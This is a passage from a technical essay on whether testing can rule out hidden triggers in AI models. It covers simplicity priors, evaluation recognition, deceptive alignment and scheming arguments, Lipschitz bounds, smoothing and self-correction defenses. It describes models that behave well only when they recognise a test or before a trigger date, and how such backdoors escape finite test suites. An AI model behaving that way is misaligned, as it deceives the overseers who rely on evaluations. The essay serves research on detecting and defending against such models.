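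A date would be a better trigger than the test recognition that models put into words. Suppose that h behaved like f only when its reasoning mentioned an evaluation. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, even the model with the highest rate of such mentions made none in 16.3% of test cases. At that rate, 26 independent tests have a 99% chance of including at least one on which h behaves like q. A check for 2030 has no such failures in a suite from 2026. The models' internal recognition may be more reliable than their written reasoning, however. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that it considers its own methods of measuring this imperfect.

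## Does training's preference for simple functions make hidden triggers unlikely?

A date check fits within any limit on description length that leaves a few dozen spare bits. The tester could instead make the weaker assumption that training can produce such a check but seldom does. This assumption is a prior, a set of probabilities that the tester assigns to functions before seeing any data. Unlike a limit, a prior of this kind rules out no functions, but it makes some far more likely than others.

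Suppose the prior weights each function in proportion to 2^(−K), where K is its description length in bits, as Solomonoff's predictor does for programs. If h is f plus a trigger that takes b extra bits to describe, f is 2^b times as likely as h. For the 15 bits that specify a starting date, this factor is about 33,000.

### One trigger or any trigger

Those odds are for one particular date, but a tester concerned about date checks has to consider every possible date. Suppose the rest of the trigger (the comparison and the rule for the new behaviour) takes c bits. With c = 10, each of the 36,525 possible date checks is about 37 million times less likely than f. Together they are only about 1,000 times less likely, because the bits needed to specify a date make each check about 36,525 times less likely, and adding up all 36,525 checks cancels that factor. Only the c bits make date checks as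 a group less likely than f, and c can be small if f already works out the date for other purposes.

By Bayes' rule, the odds after training are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two functions give to the training data. If f and h agree on every training example, this ratio is 1 and h remains 2^b times less likely than f. Agreement on tests that don't contain the trigger also leaves the odds unchanged.

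If training rewards the difference, it makes h more likely relative to f. Suppose some training examples contain the trigger, and h gives the rewarded answer twice the probability that f does. Each such example doubles the odds in favour of h, so 15 of them cancel a 15-bit disadvantage, and 30 make h about 33,000 times more likely than f. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* uses a stricter rule that gives probability zero to any function that gets a training example wrong. Under that rule, a single example that f gets wrong rules out f, whatever the value of b.

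A builder who wants the trigger can supply those examples or edit the weights directly. The prior describes what training tends to find when nobody is steering it towards a trigger, so it does not protect against someone who is. It is weaker here than a limit on description length, which applies to every h within the limit, whoever built it.

### How strong is the preference?

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for this bias in untrained networks. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and a yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, functions the network might compute. They drew random weights up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared. They measured a function's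 complexity by estimating how far its list of 128 outputs could be compressed, using a Lempel–Ziv method similar to the one used for zip files.

All the functions that appeared often were simple. Each function's probability stayed below 2^(−αK + β), where α and β are constants for the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. They extrapolated this figure from a fitted curve because 10 billion draws can directly measure only about ten orders.

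In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether the preference for simple functions at random weights affects how well trained networks generalise. They weakened the preference in tanh networks with the same seven inputs by widening the spread of initial weights. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit 64 training examples, and picking one of them at random does no better than guessing on the rest. The networks with the strong preference did well when the target function was simple. Those with the weaker preference did significantly worse, even though their random weights still produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as the average function.

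A factor of 10^25 wasn't enough because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each function's probability falls like 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, as with the dates, and the network is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. If the probability falls more slowly, complex functions are more likely as a group because there are so many of them. The preference in these experiments was strong enough to prevent that, but not to make complex functions rare as a group.

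Mingard and colleagues also combined the prior with a hard limit by discarding every function above a chosen complexity. For a learner with no preference, the error on new inputs grew in proportion to the limit, consistent with the Occam bound. Raising the limit above the target's complexity made little difference for the network with the strong preference. A preference can therefore largely replace a limit when the tester cares about average error. However, these experiments drew training and test inputs from the same small set, whereas a trigger is a condition that both training and testing miss.

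Some evidence comes from other kinds of network. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar preference for simple functions in a convolutional network labelling 1,000 photographs. In *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) report that training makes networks with two-valued weights algorithmically simpler. For large language models, Mingard and colleagues caution that preferences introduced by the training algorithm itself may also matter.

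### Conditions that never vary in training

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied the case closest to a hidden trigger, in which some inputs never occur in training. They coded each input as +1 or −1, removed every example of a chosen kind from the data, and trained networks on the rest.

In one experiment there were 16 inputs, and the correct output was x₀x₁. During training x₀ was always +1, so the functions x₀x₁ and x₁ gave identical data. The first reverses its answer when x₀ becomes −1, while the second ignores x₀. Trained networks learned a mixture,

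(1 − α) · x₁ + α · x₀x₁,

where α measures how far the unvaried input leaks into the output. If the reference model f is x₁, the off-test divergence is 2α.

The leakage was negligible in transformers where every position can use information from every other. Language models usually let each position use only earlier ones. With this restriction and embeddings that mark each position, α was at most 0.02 in seven of the eight arrangements that Abbe and colleagues tried, and 0.17 in the eighth. At 0.17, changing x₀ shrinks the output from 1 to 0.66 but keeps its sign. Without position embeddings, α reached 0.55 in one arrangement. Changing x₀ then moves the output from 1 to −0.10, a large effect for a condition that training never varied or rewarded.

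Abbe and colleagues explain the usual result as a preference for low polynomial degree. Among the functions that fit the data, the network tends to find the one with the least weight on high-degree terms. They prove this for random features models, in which training adjusts only the output weights, provided the target depends on a fixed number of inputs and the total number of inputs, n, is large. To express a term of degree k, such a model needs output weights whose squares sum to at least order n^k. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights, so it avoids high-degree terms when lower-degree ones can fit the data. For transformers, the evidence is experimental, and the preference can weaken when there are few irrelevant inputs.

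A network that followed this preference perfectly would never use an input that training held fixed. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) gives a short proof. If a fit uses such an input, replacing the input with its training value everywhere gives a function that still fits the data and has less weight on high-degree terms, so the original wasn't minimal. If the date field held one value throughout training, a minimal-degree h would have no date check in that field.

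The same preference can also create a divergence. In another experiment, the correct output was again x₀x₁, but the training data never included the case where both inputs are −1. The function x₀ + x₁ − 1 has lower degree and matches x₀x₁ on the other three combinations, but it gives −3 instead of 1 when both inputs are −1. The transformer learned a function very close to this one. A preference for simple functions therefore reduces off-test divergence only if f is the simple function that extends the training data. If f contains a necessary exception that the data omit, the model will tend not to learn it.

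### Low sensitivity leaves room for rare triggers

Transformers also tend towards functions with low average sensitivity. For a function that takes n bits and outputs one, average sensitivity is the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped individually, averaged over all possible inputs. A function that copies its first bit has average sensitivity 1. Parity, which indicates whether the number of ones is even, has average sensitivity n because flipping any bit changes the output.

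In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) trace this tendency to the weights. They prove that if a transformer's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length n, even tiny random changes to its weights will substantially change its outputs on long enough inputs. Such functions occupy a small volume of weight space, so random weights rarely produce them and training has trouble reaching them.

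Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs to a random function. The transformers filled in the missing outputs, and the resulting functions were less sensitive than the originals. Sensitivity was lower when there were fewer training examples. New transformers trained on these completed functions also tolerated changes to their weights better than those trained on the originals. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites later work by Vasudeva and colleagues, who found that for functions with more than two possible output values, lower sensitivity also goes with greater robustness and tolerance of weight changes.

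The theorem concerns very long inputs, a single output and transformers in which each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. It describes the weight settings, not the course of training. A transformer can also avoid the difficulty by writing down intermediate results. When Hahn and Rofin trained one to compute parity step by step, it remained tolerant of weight changes even at lengths of around 300.

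Most importantly for a tester, a rare trigger barely changes an average. Suppose h reverses f's answer only when 30 particular yes-or-no conditions all hold. Of the 2^30 combinations of these conditions, one activates the trigger, and 30 others are a single change away from it. The trigger can therefore alter the effect of 60 changes in all, 30 leading out of the active combination and 30 leading into it. Averaged over all combinations, this comes to

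60 / 2^30 ≈ 5.6 × 10^(−8).

The average sensitivities of h and f differ by at most this amount, whereas parity on the same 30 conditions has an average sensitivity of 30.

A trigger with k conditions can change average sensitivity by at most k · 2^(1−k), which is 1 for a single condition and about 0.02 for ten. Adding conditions makes the trigger longer to describe but harder to detect from average sensitivity, so a preference for low average sensitivity does least to prevent the triggers that random tests are least likely to find. Hahn and Rofin's theorem doesn't exclude them either, because it limits average sensitivity divided by n, and the contribution of a trigger with a fixed number of conditions to that ratio shrinks to zero as n grows.

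A preference for low degree can also fail to rule out a hidden trigger in practice. Written as a polynomial in inputs of +1 and −1, the 30-condition trigger has degree 30, so a perfect minimal-degree learner would reject it if the data allowed a lower-degree fit. But each of its coefficients is about 2 × 10^(−9), millions of times smaller than the typical variation between runs, 0.01 to 0.05, in the leakage that Abbe and colleagues measured.

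### Would simplicity favour a model that behaves well only in tests?

All these calculations treat h as f plus an exception, which makes h longer than f. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger considers a model with a different structure. It has its own long-term goal and behaves well in training because doing so will help it pursue that goal later. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment and argues that it is the default outcome of training.

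The simplicity part of the argument assumes that any capable model already knows a great deal about the world, including how people train models. A model that shares its trainers' goal must also contain a description of that goal, which takes g bits. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including one that takes only s bits to describe, but it also needs r bits of reasoning to work out which behaviour training rewards. If s + r is less than g, the deceptive model is shorter. Both models earn the same reward, so the training data can't distinguish them and their relative probability depends on the prior. If g were 100 and s + r were 80, the prior would favour the deceptive model by about a million to one.

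Hubinger makes a separate argument for cases where the outcome depends on the order in which a model learns things. A model may start with a crude goal that only partly matches what its trainers want. Extending that goal into the long term gives the model a reason to do well in training, and may be an easier change than correcting the goal.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) thinks the difference in simplicity between the trainers' goal and other goals may be quite small. A model with a good picture of the world already has concepts for what its trainers want, so its goal only has to point to one of them. A pointer to a different goal would be about as short, and goals that are prominent during training might need an even shorter one.

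Carlsmith also says that a schemer, his word for a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later, is slowed by having to reason from its long-term goal back to good behaviour. This extra work might lower its reward, or training might favour fast computation for its own sake. He doubts, though, that "simplicity favours schemers and speed disfavours them" is the right way to divide the question.

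*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* distinguishes a program's length from the number of steps it takes on an average input, and argues that a prior combining the two probably works against deception. Its author and Hubinger disagree about whether such a preference for speed is realistic. In a transformer, extra reasoning may use up some of the network's capacity without making it slower, because each token passes through the same number of layers whatever the model is computing. Reasoning that the model writes out does take more time.

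In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope attack a related argument that Carlsmith discusses, the argument that there are more possible schemers than non-schemers because schemers can have a wide variety of goals, while the goals of other models must be benign. In the general pattern given in *counting arguments in ai safety*, if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, the result is more likely to be an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

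Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning implies that neural networks will fail on new data, because far more functions fit the training examples and fail elsewhere than fit them and succeed elsewhere. Yet networks usually generalise. Belrose and Pope also object to treating possibilities as equally likely just because nobody knows which is true, and they doubt that a model has a fundamental goal separate from its behaviour.

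One reply was that networks generalise because engineers found ways to prevent overfitting, and that nobody has yet found ways to prevent scheming. The experiments with random weights count against part of this reply, since the preference for simple functions existed before any training. But that preference also depended on how the engineers set the initial weights, and networks whose initial weights had a wider spread generalised worse.

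The dispute is about how much weight to give each possibility. Mingard and colleagues' results support Belrose and Pope against any argument that counts all functions equally, but Hubinger's simplicity argument gives shorter models more weight. Its critics can object that training adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and running time are fixed in advance, rather than searching through programs that vary in both, so the length of a goal in some programming language may have little to do with how easily training finds it.

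The experiments on small networks can't settle this. They measure the complexity of a complete table of 128 outputs, and nobody could write out such a table for a language model. They also don't measure g, s or r, the lengths the simplicity argument depends on. In later discussions, Hubinger and Carlsmith both put more hope in experiments than in theoretical arguments, though Carlsmith also wanted the theory worked out further.

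## Can a restriction be tested, enforced or read off the weights?

A preference for simple functions makes some triggers unlikely, while a hard limit, such as a bound on the Lipschitz constant, rules them out. But a limit is only useful if the tester has evidence that h obeys it.

Two queries can show that h breaks a Lipschitz limit. If L = 1, the outputs at two inputs 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.1, so a difference of 0.3 breaks the limit. But no finite number of queries can confirm that h obeys the limit on a continuous input space, because h could have a narrow spike between the queried inputs. Even with finitely many inputs, h can break the limit at a single input that the tester hasn't tried.

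A Lipschitz limit is hard to check even when the program is available. Jha and Raskhodnikova's *Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy* notes that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it obeys a given limit. For logic circuits the problem is decidable but NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

### What random pairs can show

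Jha and Raskhodnikova therefore ask an easier question. Their testers accept every Lipschitz function and, with probability at least 2/3, reject any function that is "ε-far" from Lipschitz. A function is ε-far if making it Lipschitz requires changing its output on at least a fraction ε of inputs. The testers may accept or reject a function that is not Lipschitz but is closer than that.

For n yes-or-no inputs, distance is the number of values that differ. The tester picks random pairs of neighbours, which differ in one value, and checks whether their outputs differ by more than the limit allows. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2012), in *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids*, proved that on the order of n/ε pairs are enough, whatever values the outputs can take. The argument runs roughly as follows:

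1. Call two inputs a violating pair if their outputs differ by more than the distance between them allows. Repairing the function means changing at least one output in every such pair.
2. If the repair takes at least ε · 2^n changes, there are at least half that many violating pairs with no input in common. With fewer, changing both outputs in each pair would be a cheaper repair.
3. The two inputs in a violating pair may be far apart, but Chakrabarty and Seshadhri match each of these pairs to a different violating pair of neighbours.
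4. There are n · 2^(n−1) pairs of neighbours in all, so a random one violates the limit with probability at least about ε/n.

For n = 1,000 and ε = 1%, about 460,000 random pairs give a 99% chance of exposing a function that is ε-far.

Checking only neighbours doesn't work when inputs are whole numbers with a large range. For example, a function could equal 0 from 1 to 500,000 and 1,000,000 for the next 500,000 numbers. Only one pair of neighbours violates a limit of 1, yet any function that obeys the limit must differ from this one on at least half of the inputs. The tester therefore also compares numbers that are 2, 4, 8 and so on apart, which multiplies the number of pairs by a factor of log k when each input has k possible values.

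If h passes, it probably equals some Lipschitz function on all but a share ε of inputs. The bound of 2L · dist then holds on those inputs, provided none of the tests is among the exceptions. But when an input is n yes-or-no values, a single spike affects only a share 2^(−n) of inputs, so h would almost certainly pass despite the spike. A tester who can query f learns more by comparing the models directly. If f and h agree on 920,000 random inputs, the same number of queries as 460,000 pairs, they differ on at most 0.0005% of inputs with 99% confidence. Property testing is more useful when there is no reference model.

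### Correcting the outputs

The tester can put a local filter in front of h instead of checking h. For each input x, the filter evaluates h at several inputs and returns a possibly corrected output g(x). The function g must satisfy the limit everywhere, and it must equal h if h already satisfied it.

*Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (Lange, Linder and colleagues, 2023) describes a use in data privacy. An analyst sends a program to a holder of medical records, who runs it and adds random noise to the result before releasing it. If the output changes by at most 1 when one record changes, modest noise hides any individual. A dishonest analyst could submit obfuscated code whose output jumps when one particular person is ill. That person's illness acts as a trigger, and a local Lipschitz filter removes the jump without anyone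 having to find it in the code.

A simple filter uses the upper envelope and treats every input as a test:

g(x) = min over all y of [h(y) + L · dist(x, y)].

This g always obeys the limit, but computing it can mean looking up h on every input. Jha and Raskhodnikova's filter needs fewer lookups, on the order of (log n + 1)^d if each of d coordinates is a whole number from 1 to n. For n = 1,000,000 and logarithms to base 2, that is about 21 lookups for one coordinate but more than 10^13 for ten. Lange and colleagues show that with yes-or-no inputs and no useful limit on the range of outputs, the number of lookups must grow exponentially with d, even if the filter may fail with a small constant probability.

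The filter needs fewer lookups if all outputs lie between 0 and some small number r. With L = 1, two inputs at distance r or more can't violate the limit, so the envelope formula only has to consider inputs closer than r. If each input consists of d = 1,000 yes-or-no values, that takes 500,501 lookups when r = 3, but about 2.7 × 10^21 when r = 10. Lange and colleagues prove that any filter needs at least (d/r)^(cr) lookups for some constant c, so no filter can avoid the steep growth with r.

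The simple filter can also change far more outputs than necessary. If h is 3 everywhere except for a single 0, changing that 0 is enough, but the formula lowers the outputs of 500,500 other inputs instead. With high probability, Lange and colleagues' filters change at most twice as many outputs as the smallest possible repair.

For language models, a filter takes a lot of computation even with a very small range. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 10^8 neighbours that differ in one token, and with r = 2 the simple filter would run the model on all of them for every answer. The guarantee also applies only to the filtered model, so the operator would have to deploy the filter. A strict limit would also blur answers that should change abruptly, such as whether a number is prime when the prompt changes from 97 to 91.

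### The product of layer norms

A white-box tester can calculate an upper limit on L from the weights. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W can stretch distances by at most W's largest singular value, called its spectral norm, and ReLU never stretches distances. In a network that applies its layers in sequence, the stretching factors multiply, so the product of the spectral norms is a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

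The product of the layers' constants is often much too high, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. With fifty such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the product is about 10^30. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, note that calculating the exact constant of a feed-forward network is NP-hard.

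A designer can instead build a small Lipschitz constant into the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of such designs. In one of them, training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer uses exp(θ − θᵀ) as its weights. This matrix is orthogonal for every θ, so it preserves distances and the layer's constant is always 1.

If the Lipschitz limit L is known, one run of a classifier is enough to certify a radius around the input within which its answer can't change. In Euclidean distance, this radius is m/(√2 · L), where m is the lead of the highest score over the next. If f and h give the same answer on a test, they give the same answer everywhere within the smaller of their two radii. The lead matters as much as L, because dividing every score by 1,000 makes L a thousand times smaller without changing any answer or radius. Brau and colleagues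 warn that a network with L = 1 can still have radii close to zero if training ignores the lead.

### Attention

Transformers add a further problem. Their attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors in the prompt, and the weights depend on exponentials of products between vectors. Suppose that the vectors are single numbers and that a token with value t attends to two others, with values R and −R. If their weights are proportional to e^(Rt) and e^(−Rt), the output is

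R · tanh(Rt).

Its slope at t = 0 is R², which is 100 for R = 10 and 10,000 for R = 100. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) uses this kind of growth to prove that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

The vectors that reach an attention layer are not arbitrarily large, however. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that having to bound the inputs is no great limitation, because a model has finitely many possible inputs. That guarantees a finite constant but not a small one. Castin and colleagues point out that normalisation layers also keep the vectors within some length R that depends on the weights. For n tokens, and attention in which each position sees only itself and earlier ones, they prove a limit of

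√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n).

Here A is the matrix that determines the attention weights, V is the matrix applied to the vectors being averaged, and ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. If both norms are 1, R = 10 and n = 1,000, one attention head has a limit of about 5,500. The limits of twelve such layers multiply to about 10^45, without counting the rest of the network. Normalisation raises the total further, because it divides by the spread of a vector's entries and can greatly magnify small differences when that spread is close to zero.

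Castin and colleagues constructed inputs on which attention layers in BERT, an older language model, became steeper in proportion to √n, so that growth is not just a weakness of the proof. On passages of ordinary text with up to 100 tokens, the growth was closer to n^(1/4). *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) relates a local bound to the pattern of attention. If every position spreads its attention evenly, the matrix of attention weights has norm 1. If all n positions attend to the same token, a change in that token reaches every position, and the norm is √n. A tester can't get an upper limit from measurements on ordinary text, because an unmeasured prompt may be steeper.

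*BlockCert* (2025) replaces parts of a transformer with simpler components and bounds the resulting error. It assumes the Lipschitz property because nobody can yet prove a Lipschitz constant of 1 for every block of a real model over its full input space.

### Transformers trained under a limit

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to enforce the limit during training. They capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step, removed the normalisation layers, and rescaled attention so that its Lipschitz constant is finite when its inputs are bounded. They also replaced the usual sum of each block's input and output with a weighted average, because the sum can double the Lipschitz constant even if the block's own constant is 1.

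A small transformer trained on Shakespeare predicted 60% of the text correctly with L below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger baseline that may not have been carefully tuned. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and every matrix norm capped at 1 had L below 10 but an accuracy of only 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Raising the cap to 8 brought one model to 36.5%, but the bound on L rose to 10^110. Matching the baseline took a cap of 16 and four times as much training text, and the bound rose to 10^264. That bound would limit the difference between two such models to 0.2 only if every input were within 10^(−265) of a test.

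The true constant is probably far smaller. The calculation assumes that numbers inside the network grow as fast as the weights allow, but the largest in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained baseline. Newhouse and colleagues mention tighter ways to calculate the constant but leave them to future work.

Even L = 10 is a weaker limit than it seems, because Newhouse and colleagues measure changes in the output by their root mean square, which averages over all the logits. In a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, raising the logit for "yes" by 5 and lowering the logit for "no" by 5 changes the output by only about 0.03. A limit of 10 would prevent this switch from "no" to "yes" between two prompts only if their embeddings were less than about 0.003 apart, on a scale where a typical embedding has length 1.

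Some ordinary training methods also limit the weights. Muon, an optimiser that Newhouse and colleagues use, changes the norm of a matrix by at most the learning rate η in each step, while weight decay multiplies the matrix by 1 − λη. The two effects balance when the norm is 1/λ, so with λ = 0.1 a matrix that starts below 10 stays there. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) multiplies these limits to get a bound for a whole network. For twenty layers with λ = 0.1, that bound would be 10^20.

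In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images. They say Lipschitz transformers are better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

### Certificates for text

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without restricting the original model. For images, it adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote shares much, however erratic the model is.

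Text needs a different kind of noise. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced random deletion, and Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended it to text classifiers with more than two possible labels. Each copy drops each word independently with probability p. If someone substitutes r words, a copy drops all of them with probability p^r, and the remaining text is then the same as it would have been without the substitutions. The substitutions can therefore lower the winning label's share of the votes by at most 1 − p^r and raise another label's share by at most the same amount, so the label can't change if its lead is larger than 2(1 − p^r). Huang and colleagues prove that the same guarantee holds for any mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions totalling r.

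With p = 0.9, a label that wins by 99% to 1% has a radius of 6 words. Even a unanimous vote gives only 6, because 0.9^7 is below one half. The maximum is 3 for p = 0.8 and 13 for p = 0.95. Huang and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with RoBERTa, a language model they trained further on texts with deleted words:

| Task | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy without and with smoothing | Median radius in words |
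|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.8%, 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5%, 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0%, 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.2%, 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.2%, 92.1% | 8 |

Each certificate holds with 95% confidence and takes 4,000 runs of the model, in addition to 1,000 for the prediction. Accuracy fell most on film reviews. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because one word, such as "not", can reverse a review's meaning. An earlier method, TextCRS, has a radius of zero by this measure for any text longer than two words. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends deletion smoothing by letting the deletion rate vary.

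A radius of 8 words around each test covers a negligible share of possible texts, but smoothing also limits the effect of a short trigger on texts unlike any test. Suppose h matches f except when a text contains the word "Zanzibar". With p = 0.9, a single "Zanzibar" survives in 10% of copies, so any label's share of the votes differs by at most 10 percentage points between smoothed f and smoothed h. Whenever smoothed f's label leads by more than 20 points, smoothed h gives the same label. A sender can defeat this by repeating the word. If it appears 20 times, at least one occurrence survives in 88% of copies.

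Smoothing also fails if the trigger is a date field that the deletion step skips. It suits tasks such as spam detection, where a tenth of the words may be enough to choose a label, but a model can't answer a detailed question with 90% of the words deleted.

### The other restrictions

The tester can establish that a model is analytic by checking the activation function and the form of the normalisation layers in its code. But analyticity alone does not limit how far two models can differ outside a finite test suite.

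A limit on polynomial degree is harder to establish. Sampling can't confirm it, because a trigger with many conditions can exceed the limit and still affect almost no inputs. An ordinary transformer's architecture doesn't set a useful limit either, since attention can combine every position. A designer can enforce a limit by making h a sum of terms that each use at most k inputs. If the network is instead a stack of layers that square their inputs, the limit doubles with each layer and exceeds a million after twenty.

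A model's file size gives an upper limit on its description length, but for a large model that limit is far too high to be useful. If the builder supplies h as a short update to f, the size of the update gives a much lower limit.

| Restriction | How a tester can establish it | How strong the established version is |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | Check random pairs of inputs | Holds after changing a small share of outputs; can miss a narrow spike |
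| | Filter the outputs | Holds everywhere for the filtered model, but usually costs too many queries |
| | Multiply the layer norms | True for every input in the range covered, but as high as 10^264 for a competitive small transformer |
| Analyticity | Read the code | Exact, but gives no bound from a finite suite |
| Polynomial degree | Build h from terms that use few inputs | Exact, but excludes ordinary transformers |
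| Description length | Measure the file, or the update to f | Too loose for a whole large model; a short update gives a useful bound on average disagreement |

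## Which other assumptions constrain behaviour outside the tests?

A tester who can't establish a useful limit on h may still know something about the task, how a trigger's location was determined, the inputs h will receive, or how far h's weights are from f's. Any of these can support a guarantee for untested inputs, even if h is neither smooth nor simple.

### Using the structure of the task

Suppose that f multiplies a whole number by 7 and keeps the last three digits, so that f(5) = 35 and f(317) = 219. The inputs run from 0 to 999, and addition wraps round, so 999 + 1 = 0. This function is linear, meaning that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for all x and r. If h is wrong at x = 5, a tester can still use h to find f(5) without asking about 5. They pick a random number r, say 312, and calculate

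h(x + r) − h(r) = h(317) − h(312) = 219 − 184 = 35.

*Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) introduced this method, called self-correction. For any x, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any input. If h is wrong on 1% of inputs, each query has a 1% chance of a wrong answer, so both answers are right with probability at least 98%. For binary inputs, *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives the general figure as 1 − 2ε, where ε is the share of inputs on which h is wrong. At that 1% error rate, taking a majority vote over 11 independent random values of r reduces the chance of a wrong result to about 3 in 100 million.

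This holds for every x, including one that the builder of h chose as a trigger. Because the structural assumption is about f, h can be an unreadable program with errors anywhere. The tester only needs evidence that h is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, and 300 uniformly random tests on which h and f agree provide that with 95% confidence. As with a Lipschitz filter, the guarantee covers the corrected outputs and not h's own, but each correction takes only two queries.

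A tester can even work without f. The lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* describe a test that checks whether h(x) + h(y) = h(x + y) for random pairs. If a fraction δ < 1/16 of all pairs fail, h equals some linear function on at least a fraction 1 − 2δ of inputs. This bound need not hold for larger δ. For example, suppose h outputs 0 on multiples of three, 1 on numbers one above a multiple of three and −1 on numbers one below. It fails on only 2/9 of pairs but differs from the nearest linear function on two thirds of inputs.

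A program that always outputs 0 also passes this check, because it is linear. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) therefore describes a second check. If h is supposed to compute the remainder when x is divided by R, its output must rise by 1, wrapping round to 0 at R, whenever x rises by 1. The guide also applies self-correction to multiplication by splitting each of the two numbers into two random parts and adding the four resulting products. If the program is wrong on at most 1/16 of pairs, all four products are right with probability at least 3/4, and 166 repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong final answer to one in a million.

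In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to machine-learning models from untrusted suppliers. They compare it to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone seeing them. The user can check with random samples that h is accurate on average. The only security assumption is about the correct answers, for example that they are close to a linear formula.

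The original method doesn't work when inputs are real numbers in a limited range. Suppose h estimates the prices of houses of up to 200 square metres. If x = 150 and r = 180, then x + r is 330, a size at which nobody has checked h. Wrapping round to 130 doesn't help, because a house of 130 square metres has a different price from one of 330. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random inputs on a straight line with x. Each input, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, so h is probably accurate at both. They extend the line through the two outputs back to x, repeat this with new pairs and take the median of the results. The number of queries to h doesn't depend on the number of input variables, n. The method also needs no correct answers, whereas fitting a linear formula from scratch needs on the order of n.

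The drawback is that extrapolating to x magnifies errors. In a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, half the volume is more than 0.993 from the centre. If x is the centre, two random inputs on one radius are typically about 0.01 apart, and extending a line from there to x magnifies errors about a hundredfold. The theorem allows for a factor of 20n, so to get every house price right to within £1,000 with 100 variables, h must be within 50p of the true price on almost all inputs, and the true prices must be equally close to a linear formula. If the noise in the correct answers is harmless, a second method reduces the growth from order n to order n^0.9. For polynomials of degree d, errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d. With 100 variables and d = 3, that is about 700 million, ignoring constants.

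For yes-or-no inputs, written as +1 and −1, Goldwasser and colleagues can rebuild a whole clean model if the correct answers are close to a polynomial whose nonzero coefficients are all large. Shallow decision trees meet this condition. Under it, any accurate model h must have sizeable coefficients for the same terms. An algorithm by Goldreich and Levin finds those terms by querying h, and fresh examples with correct answers supply the coefficients.

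Randomised smoothing also combines several queries, but for images the queries are all close to x, so it fails if h is wrong throughout that neighbourhood. Self-correction avoids this by spreading its queries over the whole input space.

Self-correction needs a rule for computing the correct answer at x from correct answers at random inputs, and language tasks rarely have one. Adding two prompts token by token gives gibberish, and there is no known way to work out whether a contract is valid from the answers to randomly chosen questions. A tester could apply the method to arithmetic questions written in text by replacing the numbers with random ones. But only the numbers would be random, so a trigger that depends on the date or the wording would still be present in every query.

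### A trigger at a random input

Goldwasser and colleagues let an attacker choose the input on which h misbehaves, but not the task. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, do the opposite. In their setting the attacker chooses the task, but chance decides where the trigger is. They define a game for models that output 0 or 1 and belong to a known class:

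1. The attacker chooses the reference model f and the distribution D from which inputs come.
2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger.
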